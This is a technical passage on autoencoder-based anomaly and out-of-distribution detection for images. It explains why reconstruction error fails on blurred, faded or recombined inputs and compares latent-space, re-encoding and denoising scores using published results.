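The effects of different kinds of damage on the error can also cancel out. A photograph taken at dusk may have both motion blur, which lowers the VAE's error, and sensor noise, which raises it. By the linear formula, noise with a standard deviation of about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale would add back roughly what the strongest REDS blur removes, and the picture would score like a clean one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) describes a similar failure in a test on latent codes. The test flags an image if the length of its code, a vector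 of 3,072 numbers, is far from the typical length in either direction. It failed on some noise images and on images that an attacker had subtly altered. In the codes of the altered images, deviations in one part cancelled those in the other, leaving a normal total length. A reconstruction error that kept the deviation in each dimension still separated those images from clean ones.

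## Why autoencoders rebuild images they should reject

Blur lowers reconstruction error by making an image simpler. An autoencoder can also rebuild a detailed image almost perfectly even when it resembles none of the training images. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) named this failure *outlier reconstruction* in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that the training loss covers only clean images, so the error can also be low for inputs outside the training data. In an ideal detector, the error would rise wherever the density of the training data falls.

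### A proof for linear autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder has zero error on some inputs arbitrarily far from all its training data. They start with principal component analysis, which finds the d perpendicular directions in which the training images vary most. As before, x is an image minus the average training image. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are these directions, each of length 1. The encoder computes the code Vᵀx and the decoder multiplies it by V, so the projection matrix P from the previous section equals VVᵀ. The argument then takes four steps:

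1. Choose any list c of d numbers and build the input a = Vc, which is a mixture of the learned directions.
2. Encode it. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and the code is VᵀVc = c.
3. Decode it. The decoder returns Vc, which is a itself, so the error is exactly 0 for every choice of c.
4. Move a away from the data. If R is the length of the longest training code, choose c with length R + δ. The code of a is then at least δ away from every training code. Two images are never closer together than their codes, so a is at least δ away from every training image.

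Nothing limits δ. Bouman and Heskes vary the fourth step slightly by moving outward from the edge of the training codes, and they reach the same result.

A linear autoencoder trained in the usual way may not find V itself. At its best solution, the encoder computes CVᵀx for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder multiplies the code by VC⁻¹. Because C⁻¹ and C cancel, the rebuilt image is still VVᵀx and the proof holds.

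The detector missed the brightened grey patch in the first section because the patch had moved along the one direction the autoencoder had learned, overall brightness. Real images can only move so far, because pixel values stop at black and white. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, two MNIST images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, but many meaningless images still fit within that distance.

The proof shows that such inputs exist, but not that real damage produces them. The learned directions span a thin slice of the space of images, and random noise almost never falls in it, but loss of contrast moves an image towards it. If damage halves every pixel's difference from the average training image, x becomes x/2 and the squared error falls to a quarter. If the image fades completely to the average, the error is zero.

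Yoon and colleagues trained a nonlinear autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on uniform grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, meaning that nearly every grey image had a lower reconstruction error than nearly every photograph. For images of random pixels, the AUROC was 1.0.

### ReLU and sigmoid units

Most image autoencoders contain ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Along any straight path away from the training data, the units eventually stop switching, and the network keeps the same linear form from there on. The reconstruction error then stays constant if each further step in the input produces an identical step in the output. Otherwise, it eventually grows with the square of the distance.

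Suppose the training data are pairs of equal numbers between (1, 1) and (2, 2), the encoder computes z = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), and the decoder returns (z, z). This network rebuilds (100, 100) exactly, but it maps (−3, −3) to (0, 0), with a squared error of 18, because ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs.

Bouman and Heskes use a similar example and argue that ReLU networks trained on more complex data behave the same way, but they support that claim with intuition and plots, not a proof. In one plot, a small ReLU autoencoder with a single latent value was trained on 100 points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. It rebuilt some points well outside the data better than it rebuilt much of the region that the data occupied. On the opposite side of the data, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, though some errors there were still low.

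Sigmoid units map any input to a value between 0 and 1 and level off at both ends. If all the hidden units are sigmoids, the outputs are bounded, so the error has to grow far from the data. In the plots, the low-error region of such a network ended near the edge of the data. When the data formed two separate clusters, however, the sigmoids that rebuilt them overlapped in the gap, and a large area there had a lower error than many training points. Deep networks made only of sigmoids are hard to train, so image autoencoders typically use ReLU units in the hidden layers and a sigmoid only at the output, where it keeps pixel values between black and white.

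### Nonsense digits with a low error

To look for these failures in images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Its bottleneck had two values, so every code was a point on a plane. They decoded a grid of these points into images, passed each image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

A patch of very low error lay near the point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area of the training codes. The image decoded from it shares some features with the training digits but is not a digit. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepts at least one training digit would also accept this image.

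The same search on an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s found a tiny area, where the two classes meet, that produced a blend of a 0 and a 1. The blend had an error of 0.022, while the training images all had errors of at least 1.61. Another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, produced a 1 drawn diagonally, which is unusual but legitimate, and a detector ought to accept it.

The ratio of about 600 to 1 in the first experiment overstates the problem, because a decoded image contains only what the decoder can produce, whereas real handwriting has irregularities that a two-number code cannot store. In a linear autoencoder, every decoded image has zero error, including the recognizable ones. The result is still worrying because an image that shows nothing recognizable passes the threshold.

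Bouman and Heskes found these failures more easily with some training digits than others, and the random seed that set the network's initial weights also made a difference. In some runs, a low-error region disappeared after one epoch (a pass through the training images) and returned after the next. Someone who has only clean images can't tell from the reconstruction errors on those images whether a particular network has this fault.

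Autoencoders usually rebuild real unfamiliar digits less accurately than constructed ones. Yamaç and colleagues recreated the two-value autoencoder for 4, 5 and 7, tested it with the other seven digits as OOD images, and measured an AUROC of 0.866. Detection varied widely between digits. With an extended version of the network, and a threshold that flagged between 2% and 5% of each training digit, the image error flagged 97% of the 2s and 95% of the 0s, but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. Many handwritten 1s look like 7s, and many 9s look like 4s.

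### Copying, interpolation and shared parts

Researchers disagree about why nonlinear autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes the failure to an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to pass any input through unchanged. The plain autoencoder in the blur tests had a very wide bottleneck and did copy its input, reproducing sharp and blurred frames alike.

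Copying cannot explain the failures of narrow networks, though. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) studied networks in which linear maps connect a bottleneck of d values to a layer of D values on each side. By counting equations and unknowns, they show that the two maps cannot reproduce every list of D values if d is less than D/2. In fact, they cannot do this for any d less than D, because a linear map through d values has rank at most d. The narrow networks in the paper still rebuilt some of the abnormal regions in medical scans. Bouman and Heskes limited their bottleneck to two values to rule out copying, and still found the nonsense digits.

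A wide network does not always copy its input. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) trained autoencoders on CIFAR photographs and tested them with the house numbers of SVHN. Their best network with a bottleneck reached an AUROC of 0.696. The best network overall reached 0.849 and had *skip connections*, which carry information around the bottleneck. An exact copier would have scored 0.5. The benefit was not general. Simply widening the code of the same type of network gave only 0.699, and when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested with digits, skip connections lowered its AUROC from 0.985 to 0.920. Yong and Brintrup do not prove when a wide network avoids copying. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder with three latent values for two-dimensional data became almost a pure copier, so the outcome seems to depend on the architecture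 and the training.

An autoencoder can interpolate between classes even with a narrow bottleneck. Its decoder is a continuous function, so as the code moves gradually from that of a typical 0 to that of a typical 1, the output must pass through intermediate images. Yoon and colleagues demonstrated this by training an autoencoder with a single latent value on two separate clusters of points in a plane. Some points midway between the clusters had lower errors than some training points. Interpolation fits the blend of 0 and 1, but not the nonsense image from the network trained on 4, 5 and 7, because that image's code lay entirely outside the training codes. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) also distinguishes interpolation from copying. In its toy example, adding random jitter to the training inputs prevented copying when there was one class, but two classes still interfered with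 each other.

A further explanation, which Bouman and Heskes trace to research on VAEs by Havtorn and colleagues, is that unfamiliar images share low-level features with the training images. An autoencoder that can rebuild strokes and curves can also rebuild new arrangements of them. Yoon and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder trained on all ten digits:

- When they blacked out the top or bottom half of each digit, the AUROC was 0.523, barely above chance. This test is close to occlusion, and the detector failed it.
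- When they joined the top of one digit to the bottom of a digit from another class, it was 0.761.
- For pictures of clothing it was close to 1, so the network was not copying everything.

Yoon and colleagues also trained on nine digits and held out the tenth. The AUROC for the held-out digit averaged 0.677, but it was 0.537 for 9 and 0.131 for 1. Shared strokes probably explain the low score for 9, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. The 1 is the simplest digit to draw, so part of its low error may come from the complexity effect in the previous section. In a separate run with 9 held out, the AUROC was 0.626 with two latent values, 0.825 with eight and 0.525 with 32. Yoon and colleagues suspect that a larger code spreads the description of a digit over many values, which makes its parts easier to recombine.

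### Ranges that are too broad or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues describe these failures with a single geometric picture. The *learned range* is the set of all outputs an autoencoder can produce. If the autoencoder always returns the point in its range nearest to the input, the squared error is the squared distance from the input to the range. When the range is too broad, it includes points unlike any clean image, so the autoencoder rebuilds anomalies. A range that is too narrow leaves out real variation, so clean images lose detail.

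Suppose every input consists of three numbers, and all clean inputs lie on one of two lines, (t, 0, 0) or (0, t, 0). Both lines lie in the plane where the third number is 0. The squared errors for three possible ranges are:

| Input | Whole plane | Both lines | First line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean: (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| OOD, inside the plane: (3, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
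| OOD, outside the plane: (3, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Because the detector's range is the whole plane, it cannot distinguish (3, 2, 0) from a clean input. Yamaç and colleagues call this *join blindness*, where the join is the smallest flat space that contains all the clean lines. They prove that every linear autoencoder that rebuilds both lines has this problem. The sum of any two outputs of a linear map is also an output, so a range that contains (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) must also contain (3, 2, 0). A nonlinear rule can avoid join blindness by keeping whichever of the first two numbers is larger in absolute value and setting the others to 0.

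When its range is only the first line, the detector gives the clean input (0, 3, 0) a higher score than either OOD input. The corresponding failure in larger problems is *meet preference*, in which a network with too little capacity keeps the directions that all classes share and drops those that belong to one class. Averaging over the training set causes this. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, one shared direction with a variance of 1, and a separate direction for each class with a variance of 5 within that class. Over the whole set, each class's direction has a variance of only 5/10 = 0.5, so a linear autoencoder with room for one direction keeps the shared one. The proof assumes that the classes have the same average and that their separate directions are perpendicular. Real photographs satisfy these assumptions, at best, only roughly.

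In a small test of the two-line case, a linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.456 with two latent values and 0.422 with one. A ReLU autoencoder learned something close to the two lines and had an AUROC of 1.000.

An autoencoder does not necessarily return the point in its range nearest to the input, so the input's distance from the range is only a lower limit on the reconstruction error. An image inside the range can still have a high error if the encoder gives it the wrong code.

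In Cai and colleagues' tests on medical images, detection got worse with either more or fewer latent values than the best number. On one set of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.605 with 128 latent values, 0.729 with four and 0.665 with one. On a set of brain scans, it peaked at 0.871 with 32 values and fell to 0.708 with four and 0.366 with one. Four values, the best size for the X-rays, was therefore a poor choice for the brain scans. According to *MedIAnomaly* (2024), existing methods still rely on test results to find the best size, so a user who has no anomalies to test with can't use them to choose it.

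### Checks before deployment

Testing on held-out clean images cannot show that an autoencoder also rebuilds nonsense images, but an engineer can search for those images directly by decoding a grid of latent values. With two latent values, a grid with 100 steps in each direction is enough and takes 10,000 decodings. With 16 values, the same spacing would take 10³² decodings.

For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest treating the search as an optimization problem. An engineer could do this with a procedure that Yoon and colleagues use during training. It starts from a random code, decodes it and measures the reconstruction error of the resulting image. It then shifts the code slightly to lower this error, adds a little random noise, and repeats. The engineer runs it from many starting codes and judges by eye the images whose error falls below the detector's threshold, because some, like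 the diagonal 1, will be legitimate. If the nonsense images have codes far from those of clean images, a latent score such as the Mahalanobis distance may catch them.

The search has to use the exact network that will be deployed, because training with another seed or for one more epoch can change the result. If the search finds nothing, the network may still have the fault, because the search covers only images that the decoder can produce and may miss some of those.

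An easier test is to feed the detector hand-made inputs and count how many it accepts. These can include uniform grey and black images, clean images with one half covered, halves of different images spliced together, and copies with reduced contrast. If the detector accepts uniform images, it may well accept the output of a camera with its lens cap on. Adding a separate rule that flags any image with almost no variation between pixels would fix this without retraining the autoencoder.

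## Scores computed in the latent space

When an autoencoder accurately rebuilds an image that the detector should reject, the image's latent code may still be unusual. Some detectors therefore measure how far the code is from the codes of the training images. Others encode the rebuilt image and measure how much the code, or the output of the encoder's earlier layers, has changed.

### Mahalanobis distance plus reconstruction error

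Denouden and colleagues added a latent distance to the usual error:

s(x) = α · D_M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error, and D_M is the Mahalanobis distance of a code z from the mean μ of the training codes:

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

S is the covariance matrix of the training codes, which describes how much they vary in each direction, so D_M measures distance in standard deviations. If the training codes have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, a code 2 units from the mean has D_M = 1 if it lies along the first axis and D_M = 4 if it lies along the second.

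Over a set of held-out clean images, α is 1 divided by the standard deviation of D_M, and β is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the reconstruction error. An increase of one standard deviation in either quantity therefore adds 1 to the score. Choosing the weights this way requires no corrupted or out-of-distribution images.

This score can detect the brightened grey patch from the first section, which had a normal reconstruction error. If the training codes have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the patch's code of 0.90 is 5.6 standard deviations from the mean.

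### Results on unfamiliar digits

Denouden and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on each MNIST digit, with ten bottleneck sizes, and tested whether each one could tell its digit from the other nine. The AUROC values below are averages over the ten training digits. The FPR95 values are for autoencoders trained on the digit 2.

| Latent values | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, hybrid | FPR95 for digit 2, error alone | FPR95 for digit 2, hybrid |
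|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.751 | 0.658 |
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.922 | 0.474 | 0.335 |
| 16 | 0.887 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.263 |
| 64 | 0.830 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.277 |
| 256 | 0.823 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| 798 | 0.799 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Reconstruction error alone worked best with four latent values and got worse as the bottleneck widened, because a wider bottleneck lets the network rebuild unfamiliar digits too. The hybrid score kept improving up to 64 values. It was also less sensitive to bottleneck size, with an average AUROC between 0.934 and 0.959 for every size tested from 8 to 64. This matters when there are no anomalies available for tuning the bottleneck.

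With 512 or more latent values, the latent distance gave little or no benefit on average. This may be because a covariance matrix for 512 values has over 131,000 distinct entries, and each network had only about 5,000 training digits to estimate them from.

The hybrid score can also make detection worse. With digit 5 as the normal class and two latent values, adding the distance to the error raised FPR95 from 0.272 to 0.656 and lowered AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. With so few values, the codes of many other digits probably fell among those of the 5s, so the distance added more noise than information. With 32 values, the hybrid reached an FPR95 of 0.202 and an AUROC of 0.944 for the same digit, better than error alone at any latent size.

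For digit 2 with 16 latent values, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.827 and an FPR95 of 1.000, which are hard to reconcile. Denouden and colleagues probably used the other convention for FPR95, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar digits. An FPR95 of 1.000 then means that catching 95% of the other digits required flagging every 2. This would happen if most 1s, which make up about an eighth of the other digits, had lower errors than nearly all the 2s. The precision figures in the same tables also fit this reading. If it is right, the hybrid score reduced the share of 2s falsely flagged from 100% to 26%. The AUROC values are the same under either convention.

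All these tests used unfamiliar digits, not corrupted ones, and each network had a single digit as its normal class. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) compared the hybrid score with plain autoencoder error on more varied images, using 15 pairs of datasets. In some pairs, the OOD set consisted of flipped copies of the training images. The hybrid score had the higher AUROC on 12 pairs, and its average AUROC was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for plain autoencoder error.

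The gains were uneven. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on digits, AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.949. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers, it rose only from 0.032 to 0.045, so house numbers still almost always scored lower than photographs. A diffusion model that reconstructed each image from many levels of added noise reached 0.979 on this second task.

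### How damage moves the code

The linear autoencoder shows why latent distance might not help with smooth images. Let cᵢ be an image's code along the i-th principal direction, and let λᵢ be the variance of the training codes in that direction. Codes in different principal directions are uncorrelated, so

D_M² = Σ cᵢ² / λᵢ

For clean images this averages d, the number of latent values.

White noise with variance σ² adds σ²/λᵢ to each term on average. This increase is small because the encoder keeps the directions with the largest variances. If λᵢ = 1 and σ = 0.1, each term rises by 1%. Pixel error detects noise much better because it measures the directions that the encoder discards.

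**Blur and loss of contrast.** Blur multiplies each cᵢ by a factor bᵢ between 0 and 1, so the code moves towards the mean of the training codes and the average of D_M² falls from d to Σ bᵢ². Blur also lowers the pixel error of a linear autoencoder trained on varied photographs, so both parts of the hybrid score fall. Fading an image towards the average training image has the same effect, and a completely faded image gets the lowest possible score, zero.

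**Brightness and occlusion.** Brightening an image shifts its code in one direction, and the detector can catch the shift once it is large compared with the brightness differences among clean images. The shift must therefore be much larger for a mixture of day and night photographs than for pictures taken under studio lights. A large black patch changes the coarse structure of a scene and may push its code outside the usual range, while a grey patch close to the average image is more likely to pull the code towards the centre of that range.

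No ImageNet-C results for the hybrid score directly test these predictions. The SVHN result fits them, because house numbers generally have less fine detail than CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector could also flag unusually small distances. With 64 normally distributed latent values, D_M² for clean images averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 11. Damage that shrinks every value by 20% lowers the average to 41, about two standard deviations below the clean average.

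### Distance to the nearest training codes

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training codes as one oval cloud, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the codes lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Every training code then has D_M = 1.41, while the empty centre of the circle has D_M = 0 and is scored as the most normal point. The distance to the nearest training code avoids this error because it is close to 0 on the circle and 1 at the centre.

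Guo and colleagues had already combined nearest-neighbour distance with autoencoders in 2018. Denouden and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works, but object to how much computation and memory it needs. For a million training images with 64 latent values each, a nearest-neighbour detector must store 64 million numbers and search them for each new image. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean and the covariance matrix, 4,160 numbers in total.

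Other researchers have changed how the detector describes the training codes:

- Roy et al. (2023), in *A Latent Space Correlation-Aware Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Skewed Data*, add a robust Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error. A robust estimate of the mean and covariance is one that a few extreme training codes cannot distort much.
- *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) estimates how densely the codes of normal data fill each part of the latent space, and scores an image by the density at its own code.
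- *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data using Semi-Supervised Autoencoders* (2021) measures a Mahalanobis distance only after inferring the code of the undamaged image.

Nearest-neighbour distance may also fail to detect blurred images. If 64 latent values follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, two typical codes are about 11.3 apart, but a typical code is only about 8 from the mean. A blurred image whose code has moved towards the mean is therefore usually closer to its neighbours than a clean image is.

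*Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) decodes the training codes nearest to the new image's code, compares the new image with the decoded images, and adds the latent distance to the score. The decoder can't simply reproduce an unfamiliar input, because it works from the codes of training images.

*ARES* (2022) takes a new image's reconstruction error and subtracts the median error of the training images with the most similar codes. This could help detect blur. Mild blur mostly removes fine detail that a narrow code does not contain, so a blurred photograph should have a similar code to sharp photographs with a similar layout, but a lower reconstruction error. A detector that flagged large differences in either direction might catch the blurred photograph, if photographs with similar codes also have similar amounts of detail.

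### Re-encoding error

A detector can also run the encoder twice. It encodes the image, decodes the result, encodes the rebuilt image, and measures the distance between the two codes:

s(x) = ||E(x) − E(D(E(x)))||

For an ideal linear autoencoder, this score is zero for every possible input. With the encoder Vᵀ and the decoder V from the previous section, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

E(D(E(x))) = VᵀVVᵀx = Vᵀx = E(x)

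A clean photograph and a screen of static both get a score of 0. Adding the invertible matrix C from the previous section does not change this. Any signal must therefore come from non-linear layers, from imperfect training, or from a second encoder that does not exactly reverse the decoder.

The re-encoding error can be 0 even when the autoencoder has non-linear layers. The small ReLU network from the previous section reconstructs (−3, −3) as (0, 0), which gives a large pixel error. But it encodes both points as 0, so the re-encoding error is 0.

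The score has two further limits when the detector uses the same encoder twice. First, two images with the same first code get the same score, so noise that the encoder filters out has no effect, although it raises the pixel error. Second, an image that the network rebuilds perfectly scores zero, because the encoder receives the same input both times. Re-encoding cannot catch such an image even if it is nonsense.

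*GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) uses a separate encoder for the second pass, with the same design as the first but its own weights. During training, this encoder learns to give rebuilt clean images the same codes that the first encoder gave the originals. A discriminator learns to tell original images from rebuilt ones, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. The anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between the original image's code and the rebuilt image's code.

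Akcay and colleagues expected the first encoder to capture an anomaly that the decoder could not reproduce. The second encoder would then receive an image without the anomaly and return a different code. But on MNIST, the network reconstructed 2s accurately although it had never trained on them, and the two codes still differed enough to separate the 2s from familiar digits. A single encoder would have given nearly equal codes for nearly equal images, so the codes probably differed because the second encoder was trained separately and had to match the first only on clean images. In the linear case, separate training is not enough if the clean codes vary in every latent direction. A linear second encoder trained to its optimum then reverses the decoder exactly, and the score is again 0.

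GANomaly's second encoder takes as input the image decoded from the first encoder's code, so the method should also miss noise that the first encoder discards. Blur should be hard to detect if it moves codes towards the middle of the training codes, where the two encoders are likely to produce similar codes. The method is more likely to detect objects that change the code and that the decoder cannot reconstruct.

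Akcay and colleagues tested objects of this kind, though not image corruption. On X-ray patches of baggage, the AUROC was 0.747 for guns, 0.662 for gun parts and 0.520 for knives. On a second collection of X-rays, it was 0.882 for complete firearms. They attribute the poor result for knives to the knives' simple shape. A weapon in a bag resembles occlusion more than noise or blur, so these results give some reason to expect the score to detect patterned objects and miss plain ones.

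### Errors summed over the encoder's layers

The final code is only the last of several descriptions that an encoder computes. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2020), in *RaPP*, short for "reconstruction along projection pathway", compare the original and rebuilt images in the hidden layers as well. Let h₀(x) be the image itself, and let hᵢ(x) be the output of the encoder's i-th layer. The plain score adds up the squared differences:

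SAP(x) = Σᵢ ||hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̂)||²

The term for i = 0 is the ordinary pixel error, and the term for the last layer is the squared re-encoding error. The method adds only one pass through the encoder and needs no retraining.

Layers with large outputs can dominate this sum. The normalised score, NAP, corrects for that in three steps, which RaPP's inventors set out in a patent (Yoon, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Novelty Detection Using Deep Learning Neural Network*):

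1. Join the differences from all layers into one long vector, d(x) = h(x) − h(x̂).
2. Compute this vector for every training image, subtract the mean μ, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions in which the differences vary and Σ contains the amount of variation in each.
3. Score a new image by NAP(x) = ||(d(x) − μ)ᵀVΣ⁻¹||².

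Apart from a constant factor, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the difference vector. If a unit's difference has a standard deviation of 10 among clean images, a value 5 above its mean is half a standard deviation away. If another unit's difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, a value 1 above its mean is ten standard deviations away.

Kim and colleagues compare two passes through the encoder, rather than the encoder's layers with the decoder's, because ordinary training does not make those layers correspond. They argue that the second pass gives the hidden reconstruction that a properly matched decoder would have produced. Shin and Kim (2020), in *Extended Autoencoder for Novelty Detection with Reconstruction along Projection Pathway*, point out that this argument assumes perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders do not achieve. They trained the decoder so that original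 and rebuilt clean images would have similar codes. On MNIST this gave an AUROC of 0.967 after two epochs, compared with 0.974 for an ordinary autoencoder after 100, so the change saved training time but did not improve detection.

In the patent's tests, the researchers trained on nine MNIST digits and held out the tenth. A plain autoencoder's AUROC, averaged over the ten choices of held-out digit, was 0.825 with pixel error, 0.881 with SAP and 0.899 with NAP. SAP and NAP left out the pixel term in these image tests, so the improvement came from the hidden layers. The improvement was smaller for pictures of clothing, where the AUROCs were 0.712, 0.725 and 0.734, respectively.

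The digit 1 again produced a reversed ordering with pixel error (AUROC 0.367), but NAP separated it clearly from the other nine digits. Normalised hidden differences can therefore catch some simple images that pixel error ranks as unusually normal.

It is doubtful that this extends to blur. In a linear encoder, the difference in each layer is that layer's weights applied to the pixel residual x − x̂. If blur shrinks all the fine detail in the residual by the same factor, it also shrinks every term of SAP and NAP. Noise should stand out in NAP, because clean photographs vary little in their finest details and NAP gives those directions a large weight. The improvement for the digit 1 must come from non-linear layers or from the correction for normal variation. The RaPP experiments did not include blurred photographs, so they do not show whether either helps with blur.

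The best choice of layers is also uncertain. In the patent's experiments on MNIST, adding more layers generally improved detection, and the layers near the input were the most useful. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (Thil, Read and colleagues, 2025) cites later work on machine monitoring in which the latent code alone gave better results. Its own tests used each score to predict how long a jet engine would last, based on sensor data. Restricting NAP to the code lowered the prediction error from 20.67 to 18.32 on one dataset but raised it from 16.40 to 24.05 on another. The tests did not use images, so they are weak evidence about photographs.

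### A detector for low-quality photographs

Nanaumi, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Low-Quality Image Detection by Hierarchical VAE*, tested a form of re-encoding directly on corrupted photographs. Their network is a VAE with dozens of levels of latent variables. The higher levels hold coarse properties such as the direction of a face or the colour of the hair, and the lower levels hold details specific to one picture. The detector scores an image as follows:

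1. It encodes the image and keeps only the levels above a chosen level k.
2. It draws the lower levels at random from the prior and decodes everything into a *partial reconstruction*, which has the coarse content of the original but invented details.
3. It encodes the partial reconstruction and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over the higher levels. A large divergence leads to a flag.

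The partial reconstruction of a clean face is another plausible face with the same pose and lighting, while that of a noisy face often breaks down into distorted colours and shapes. Discarding the details also prevents the network from copying a damaged input.

The detector chooses between two values of k for each image. It measures M, the average strength of the image's high spatial frequencies, and uses the smaller k if M is above a threshold and the larger k otherwise.

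Nanaumi and colleagues trained only on clean images and tested 19 corruptions at the mildest severity on FFHQ-256, a set of 256 × 256 pixel portraits. The table shows the AUROC of their score, of the same network's likelihood (images with low likelihood are flagged), and of PANDA, a detector that adapts the features of a pretrained network.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Partial reconstruction | PANDA |
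|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of four types) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.935 |
| Blur (average of five types) | 0.046 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Fog | 0.033 | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| Contrast | 0.026 | 0.998 | 0.703 |
| Snow | 0.941 | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| JPEG compression | 0.564 | 0.974 | 0.860 |
| Frost | 0.908 | 0.934 | 0.898 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.434 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Saturation | 0.284 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
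| Pixelation | 0.726 | 0.774 | 0.723 |
| Spatter | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.692 |
| Brightness | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.525 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.495 | 0.913 | 0.795 |

The likelihood column shows the same reversal on blur that Yamaç and colleagues found with VAE reconstruction error. With the same network, the partial reconstruction score raises the AUROC on blur from 0.046 to 0.998, the best result on blur among the latent scores.

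The re-encoding score's failure on brightness makes sense because clean portraits vary in lighting and the higher levels encode that variation. The network can therefore produce another bright face whose code matches the input's. Distance from the training codes might work better if the brightening were strong enough, but at the mildest severity that distance may well stay within the normal range.

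The frequency measure M may explain much of the performance on blur, fog and contrast. All three weaken high frequencies, so M alone could probably separate many of these pictures from sharp portraits. Scores computed with different values of k may also differ in typical size, so the choice of k could itself affect the ranking. When Nanaumi and colleagues pooled all the corruptions, the AUROC was 0.900 with the two-way choice of k and 0.809 with k fixed at 54. They did not report how well M works as a detector by itself, so it is unclear how much the latent comparison contributes to detecting blur.

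Portraits are also an easy case because they all have a similar layout and level of detail. On ImageNet-64, which contains ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the pooled AUROC was 0.762, below PANDA's 0.799. Choosing k by frequency improved the result by only 0.018 over a fixed k of 35. This would be expected if M provided much of the signal for portraits, since clean ImageNet photographs range from plain skies to dense foliage, which makes a low M a much weaker sign of an anomaly.

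## Training the detector to reject damaged copies

An autoencoder trained only on clean images has no information about what damage looks like. Engineers can provide that information by using a program to damage clean images and changing the training loss so that the network does not reproduce the damaged copies accurately. The detector's behavior then depends partly on which kinds of damage they chose.

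### Denoising autoencoders

A *denoising autoencoder*, which Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2008, receives a damaged copy x̃ of a clean image x and learns to return x. Training minimizes

||x − D(E(x̃))||²

In use, the detector passes each image through the network without adding damage and measures how much the output differs from the input. If the network has learned to remove damage, a damaged image differs from its output by about the size of the damage, while a clean image comes back nearly unchanged. Copying the input does not minimize the training loss, so the network can have a wide bottleneck, or even skip connections, and keep the fine detail of clean images.

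The kind of damage used in training strongly affects how well the detector works. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on tumour-free brain scan slices of 128 × 128 pixels. They scored each pixel of new slices by how much the network changed it, and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all catch rates. With independent noise at every pixel, this area was 0.325. It rose to 0.833 when they drew the noise on a grid of 16 × 16 points and enlarged it smoothly, which gives soft light and dark blobs.

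A plausible reason is that a network trained on fine grain learns to remove fine grain, whereas a tumour is a smooth region many pixels wide. The grain need not match the size of the anomaly exactly, since coarse noise worked best in a test with artificial bright spheres from 5 to 50 mm across, whatever their size. Tumours in these scans are also fairly easy to find, since a simple brightness threshold on one type of scan reached 0.798 without any training.

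Other experiments suggest that ordinary noise is a weak choice. *Graph Regularized Autoencoder and its Application in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports no noticeable improvement from Gaussian noise, although a different way of adding noise did help. *Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption* (2023) trains a second network to generate the noise. If the mixing ratio of image and noise is fixed, that network could in theory cancel the image completely, leaving a uniform picture from which the original cannot be restored.

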